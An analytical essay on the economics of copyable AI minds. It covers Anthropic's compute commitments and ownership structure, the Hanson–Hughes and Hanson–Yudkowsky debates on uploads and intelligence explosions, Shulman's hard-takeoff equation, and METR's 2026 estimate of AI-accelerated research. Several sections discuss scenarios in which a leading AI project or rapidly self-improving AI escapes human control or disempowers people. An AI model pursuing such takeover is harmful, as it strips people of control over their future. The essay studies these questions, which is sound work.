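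These contracts are also Anthropic's greatest risk. Tully counted $630 billion in seven agreements in the October version of the filing, and 70% of that could not be cancelled. If a free model took half of Anthropic's customers, the company would still owe the money. The $895 billion is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. But it would come to $45 billion a year if spread evenly over the two decades Rijo mentions, not much more than the $39 billion a year Anthropic was already spending on computing. The company can probably afford that as long as customers keep coming.

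Customers have benefited from buying AI work, and if GitHub's saving on its Copilot rewrite is typical, they gain far more than the companies that sell it.

Ordinary investors could share in Anthropic's profits, much as Hanson recommended in 1994, but they wouldn't control the company. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a share that pays no dividends. A separate trust, which also has no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board.

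### Did Hanson want a pampered elite?

James Hughes raised the question of control in *Citizen Cyborg*. He described Hanson's future as one in which a few successful uploads rule a vast population of others, who work for the price of electricity and disk space. In Hughes's account, Hanson dismissed redistribution and judged this world only by its total output.

In his 2006 debate with Hughes, Hanson denied nearly all of this. He said he had written nothing about a ruling elite or differences in wealth between uploads, only about differences in how many copies each had, and had never mentioned gross domestic product. He had also proposed a tax on uploads to compensate people who lost out, so he had not dismissed redistribution. He said his purpose was to forecast, and that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the easiest to analyse.

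Hughes answered that an essay subtitled "The crack of a future dawn" didn't read like a neutral forecast. He had recently heard Hanson present the same scenario in Oxford without suggesting a political remedy. Hughes owned mutual fund shares and might gain from the boom, but he still felt that unaccountable elites would decide his future. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a law reserving 30% of every upload's computing time for its own enrichment. Hanson doubted that regulators could raise upload wages to more than ten times the unregulated level, because employers would have so much to gain from cheating.

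Hanson was right to tell Hughes that his scenario is consistent with either widespread or concentrated ownership, and he did not predict in it that a few uploads would become very rich. But he came close to predicting this elsewhere. *Racing Toward The Spike* quotes him as expecting the typical copy to live near subsistence, while an upload that limited its copying might "turn an initial nest egg into fabulous wealth". Hughes also had a point about ownership. Hanson's claim that most people would gain holds if they own roughly equal shares of each kind of wealth, including the firms that lend to uploads, but he gave little reason to expect that they would.

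The novelist David Brin argued that Hughes was blaming Hanson for a scenario Hanson had only described, and that people should explore a scenario before prescribing remedies for it. Hughes eventually accepted Hanson's assurance that the essay was meant as analysis, though he remained sceptical. He also admitted he didn't know whether a family of copies should count as one rich person or many poor ones, and suggested a legislature with two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies.

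### What mass-produced minds could claim

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, considered what would follow if digital minds had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake. A company couldn't then simply keep everything its copies earned, but the minds' claims could be so strong that little would remain for humans.

Part of the reason is that digital minds could need few resources. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A government with that much energy to give away would have to choose between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life. Digital minds might also enjoy more intense pleasures than people, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom call a mind that gets far more well-being out of the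 same resources a "super-beneficiary".

Suppose a country spends $10 trillion a year on a basic income for 300 million people, or about $33,000 each. If 30 billion digital minds also qualify, the payment falls to about $330 each. That is plenty for a mind that costs $100 a year to run, but a person would starve on it. The minds would also have 99% of the votes and could rewrite the tax and property laws. To prevent these outcomes, a government would have to favour humans over minds with equal moral status, or restrict how fast the minds could reproduce.

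Shulman and Bostrom defend some restrictions by imagining humans who could reproduce in the same way. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would probably make parents post a bond for each child's support, or issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, they might have to share one vote with their copies. Rules that would be fair to humans with these abilities could also be fair to digital minds. Unlike Hanson's loans, which leave the copy to earn the money, a bond would require the parent to put it up before making the copy.

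They also propose dividing resources so that humans receive 0.01% and super-beneficiaries receive 99.99%. This would produce almost as much total well-being as giving the digital minds everything. Humans could also do very well if digital minds made the world rich enough. In an economy a million times the size of today's, 0.01% would be a hundred times what the world now produces.

The harder problem is making the digital minds keep to the bargain once they vastly outnumber us. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of minds that live well and want to preserve the arrangement. They think this may be acceptable, but recognise that many people would object to parents genetically engineering their children to hold particular opinions. Hanson's corporation would at least be choosing to upload someone who was already meek.

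## Would self-improving AI make the economics irrelevant?

Anyone who hopes to profit from selling copies needs some years to sell them. Justin Corwin made that assumption explicit in his SL4 essay of December 2004. To give investors a conservative estimate, he had to assume that AI would affect the economy before it changed everything else, that its abilities would stay stable long enough for people to price AI products, and that the developers would keep control of what they had built. Developers might lose that control if governments took the AI away, rivals made the same breakthrough, or thieves copied the software.

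He didn't expect AI to stop at human level. A design might reach its limit at the intelligence of a mouse or a dolphin, he wrote, or so far above us that nobody could measure it. He had more hope that hardware would limit AI's growth. If a mind needs a large computer, it can't grow much until someone builds a larger one, and he thought this would allow at least a few years of ordinary business.

Corwin imagined AI progressing through a series of plateaus, starting with something like a simple animal. Later the bottleneck would be training AIs and transferring what one had learned to another, and he expected this to be the best time to make money. People would still make the hardest decisions, and ordinary programs would make the simplest ones. AI would handle whatever was too general or too expensive to program but didn't need a person, and it would take over more work from both people and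 ordinary programs. He had no evidence for how long this would last, but thought the next series of plateaus might need a completely new theory of AI.

His transfer bottleneck is a kind of fitting cost. Copying an entire mind avoids it, but the bottleneck returns when the design changes. A company that builds a new generation of language model usually can't load the old weights into the new model, so it has to pay for another long training run.

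Yudkowsky replied almost line by line on 29 December. He wrote that if AI improves only as fast as people build better computers, there can be "a nice little decade when AI makes money". But if an AI that is still less capable than a human can usefully rewrite itself, it might improve so quickly that the decade never happens. He called this rapid improvement going "FOOM". Commercial success could trigger it, if the AI earned a billion dollars and the directors bought it a new supercomputer.

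He also objected to drawing the plateaus against time. His own graphs plotted ability against hardware and knowledge. A long flat stretch on such a graph might take decades if people have to supply the knowledge, but very little time if the AI does.

Corwin assumed that people would improve AI at a human pace. Yudkowsky's objection matters only if an AI can find new improvements faster than it uses up the old ones. He didn't argue for that in his reply, which was more about whether anyone would survive than about the size of the market. He had argued for it six years earlier on the Extropians list, mostly with Hanson.

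### Hanson's question about easy improvements

In September 1998, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program designed to be good at improving its own code. He thought the program would eventually reach a point where each gain in intelligence made it efficient enough to find the next one. Max More doubted that AI could go straight from human level to drastically superhuman.

Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's forecast was based on, if not other cases in which intelligence had grown. He drew three lessons from the hundred thousand years in which people had been making themselves more capable. People try the easy improvements with big benefits first, which offsets their growing skill at making improvements. The whole economy improves together, rather than one creature improving alone. Most progress comes from many small steps. Hanson therefore asked why an isolated seed AI would find a long series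 of large, easy improvements.

Yudkowsky answered that he was reasoning from the design: "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work." He argued that evolution improved the human brain, but the better brain didn't improve evolution. A seed AI, however, would be working on the process that improves it. He expected sudden leaps separated by bottlenecks, because progress would continue when each gain was enough to produce the next and stall when it wasn't. He saw the history of AI as a few great successes among many failures. One of the successes was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that used its rules of thumb to improve those same rules.

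Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat had concluded that most of the big gains had already been made and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wrong, since Cyc, Lenat's project to collect those pieces, had met none of its major goals. He added that physicists can state the main idea of general relativity in two sentences, but it takes years to understand them. This is a good answer to Hanson's one-page test, but it also supports Hanson, because those years of study are part of the work of gaining the insight.

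Later that month Hanson offered a simple model, which Yudkowsky quoted and welcomed as the kind of argument he had wanted to hear. In the model, an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10% better. As the AI improves, it can try ideas faster. But it has already used the most promising ones, so it has to try more ideas for each success, and each idea takes more work.

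Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's first improvement to itself takes a week and each improvement makes it 10% faster. If each improvement takes 5% more work than the last, the waits shrink so quickly that the AI could in principle make infinitely many improvements within 22 weeks. If each takes 15% more work, progress slows, and after 22 weeks the AI has made about fifteen improvements and is about four times as fast. In this model, the dispute is whether the work grows by more or less than 10% each time.

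Yudkowsky replied that an AI that became smarter could write a new and better list. If it couldn't, it would be stuck until a programmer helped. Hanson granted this, but said that other kinds of growth also produce new ideas, and they have rarely grown faster than exponentially. Hanson had the better evidence, since he could cite real cases and Yudkowsky had only a design that nobody had built. But none of Hanson's cases included a mind that could rewrite itself, so such a mind might still be different.

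### More researchers or more computers?

Yudkowsky had also written an essay in which computers take over the research that makes computers faster. They need two years to double their own speed. Working twice as fast, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months for the one after that. The time keeps halving, so their speed becomes infinite after four years.

In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) objected that extra researchers had never had this effect. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers weren't doubling in speed three times as often. He also believed hiring more computer designers hadn't shortened the doubling time in proportion, though he asked whether anyone had figures. Yudkowsky answered that the passage was meant to illustrate feedback and wasn't a technical argument.

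In October 2000, during a discussion of robots, Hanson suggested that AI research might be "mostly hardware limited". If so, it would be best to do very little research at first, invest the money, and spend it when computers were good enough. A million dollars that earns 5% a year grows to about $2.7 million in 20 years. If the price of computing halves every two years, that money buys about 2,700 times as much computing as the original million would have bought at the start.

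A hardware shortage could support either side of the takeoff dispute. If researchers are short of computers, a thousand copies of a good researcher won't help much, because the copies need computers too and leave fewer for experiments. But if a lack of hardware has been holding AI back, software might improve very quickly once hardware is plentiful.

### Emulations go foom

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in November 2008 on Overcoming Bias. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) described how a race to build the first brain emulation might go. Dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He couldn't see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The groups would then look for shortcuts that made emulations cheaper to run, and would easily cut the cost by several orders of magnitude before the work got harder.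 Somebody would start selling copies as soon as they cost much less than a professional's wages. Hanson thought the leader might make trillions, but he didn't think it could take over the world, because information about its methods would leak.

Carl Shulman, who later wrote with Nick Bostrom about the claims of digital minds, replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He asked why the leading project would sell its copies. He argued that by the time an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can improve its own product more cheaply with copies than by hiring. It can run a copy fast enough to learn a new field and then duplicate it many times, so it is limited by its supply of computers rather than experts.

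Shulman wrote this as an equation. Let $s$ be the number of researcher-years that people and copies have spent on improving emulations, $h$ the amount of hardware the project has, and $e$ the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Efficiency depends on how much research the project has done, so

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h\,e(s)$$

Suppose a thousand people worked for five years to make the first affordable emulation, so $s$ starts at 5,000, and the project then gets enough computers to run a million copies. The table shows how long the software's efficiency would take to double, depending on how much each doubling of total research improves it.

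| Doubling total research multiplies efficiency by | First doubling of efficiency | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3.7 days | 58 days | 5.1 years |
| 2 | 1.3 days | 1.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 4 | 13 hours | 3 hours | 34 minutes |

Hanson's diminishing returns resemble the top row of the table, and Yudkowsky's FOOM resembles the bottom row. With ten times the hardware, every time in the table is a tenth as long, but progress in the top row still slows down. Shulman's equation therefore doesn't quite support his view that ten times the hardware could turn steady growth into an immediate explosion.

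Even so, the top row should worry Hanson. With a million copies, the project's software becomes 32 times as efficient in under four months and about a hundred times as efficient in a year. If he is right that the leader might be a year ahead, its advantage could be very large even with diminishing returns.

The model's weak point is counting a million copies as a million researchers, which greatly overstates their progress on work that is hard to divide. If a thousand times as many researchers made only about 32 times as much progress, the first doubling in the middle row would take seven weeks instead of thirty hours, and later ones would take longer still. The model also assumes that all the computers run researchers, leaving none for experiments.

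### Wholesale copies

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a project that uses a copy for its own research gives up the rent it could have earned on that copy, so it pays as much as anyone else would. Yudkowsky answered that the leading project gets its copies wholesale while others pay retail, and that this advantage grows over time.

The answer depends on how many companies rent out copies. If many do, Hanson is right, and a company that keeps a copy for itself gives up the market wage that copy could earn. A monopolist gives up less, because renting out another copy lowers the price of all its copies. In the earlier example, clients spend a fixed amount on contract lawyers, so a company that owned all the lawyers would earn nothing by renting out one more. It could instead put that copy to work on research for only the cost of the computer, so it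 would have the advantage Yudkowsky describes until it lost its monopoly.

The economist James Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman agreed, provided that lenders expected to be repaid. They might not expect that if the winner of the race would be too powerful for a court to make it repay them.

Shulman also doubted that the project would remain a business. He argued that a government that understood what emulations could do would nationalise it, and could give it a large share of the country's server farms. States and ruling groups usually spare people partly because they can trade with and tax them, and that reason would disappear once human labour was worth less than the cost of keeping a human alive. Hanson said these comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants". He saw emulation as one more technology that displaces competitors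 by lowering costs, and thought Shulman's prediction of war depended on assuming one. The disagreement matters because Hanson expected humans to live on their investments, which would be worth nothing if nobody respected property.

Yudkowsky agreed with most of what Shulman said, but he thought emulations were "just people in silicon instead of carbon" and couldn't see how anyone could make them a thousand times more efficient without understanding how they worked. He argued that anyone who could make them that efficient could also make them smarter, and then Hanson's scenario of humans living off the emulations' labour would no longer be believable. When Yudkowsky remarked that a slow enough FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity, Hanson agreed and said that most FOOMs might therefore be slow.

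### A chain reaction with delays

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a question about returns. He asked how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself, and he used the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi's team in 1942, to show why the exact number matters. In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that cause further fissions. If each fission causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and output doubled every two minutes.

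The output doubled that slowly only because a few of the neutrons arrive late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same value, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, new chip factories are like the late neutrons, while better code and rented servers are like the immediate ones, since an AI can use them without waiting for anyone to build anything. Yudkowsky thought an AI might become very powerful with these before it needed any new factories. The alternative he roughly attributed to Hanson is a reaction just above 1, in which AIs speed up the economy gradually.

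Copying allows quick growth until the copies fill the computers that already exist. After that, each new copy needs a new chip or has to displace something else. Cheap copying therefore speeds up the start of a takeoff and worsens the shortage of computers.

Yudkowsky also considered what a larger population of researchers would achieve. His example was a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov took four months to beat more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The crowd played far better than its best members could have alone. Yudkowsky argued that it would have done better still if its members could have copied chess skill from one another. He later noted that Kasparov had been reading the crowd's online discussions, which weakens the example.

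Yudkowsky was much gloomier about science. He thought it had progressed no faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, despite far more scientists, and found it plausible that Intel had to keep adding researchers just to maintain its usual pace. If the cause is that discoveries have to build on one another, or that problems are getting harder, copies will have the same difficulty. He mostly blamed human institutions, and copying would remove some of the waste he listed, such as years of schooling for every scientist. But bad funding decisions would waste the work of copies as easily as that of people.

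Thomas McCabe had argued more simply on SL4 in June 2008 that a billion PCs can do vastly more thinking than one, yet are hardly more complex because they are nearly identical.

Hanson didn't change his mind. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that academic subjects often seem to reduce to a few simple essences, while organisms and industries improve through many small changes. He expected intelligence to be more like an industry, and said he would like to see examples of single innovations that had made a big difference.

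### How much does AI speed up AI research?

By late 2026, AI companies had started to measure this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

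METR based this mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR said that may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

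The index measures how fast the models improve, whatever the cause. METR had to rely on judgment to estimate how much of the change came from AI, and guessed about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 0.8 of that increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without it, so AI makes its progress about two-thirds faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

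This is the feedback that Corwin left out, and it is already too large for an economist to ignore. But we can't tell from a doubled pace which row of the table Anthropic is in. If the pace stays at double, investors will get two years of progress every year and can plan for it. That would fit Hanson's 1998 observation that growth rates have changed suddenly in the past, but growth has never suddenly jumped to a new level. A FOOM would require each doubling of the pace to arrive sooner than the last.

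METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

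Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but DeepMind's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which DeepMind attributed to additional computing and organisational investment. In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

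The two statements don't have to conflict. DeepMind's index measures the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was describing its cause and gave no number. If research problems are getting harder, a laboratory might need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace. The same thing happens in Hanson's list of ideas when the work grows about as fast as the AI improves. AI may also have become more useful between the October report and the interview.

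In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, addressed the different question of how much of the improvement in models comes from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. He wrote that algorithms have dominated in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI could improve a great deal without waiting for new chip factories. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is close to what Hanson suspected in 2000.

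Yudkowsky told Corwin that an AI company would either have years of profitable business or a FOOM. Anthropic's sales have grown rapidly while its research has accelerated, and it has spent much of its revenue on the new supercomputers he warned about. He could fairly answer that its models haven't reached his threshold yet. Anthropic's customers and the copies of its models that do research need the same scarce chips. Whenever Anthropic gives more chips to research, it gives up sales, which is the opportunity cost Hanson tried to explain to Yudkowsky in 2008.
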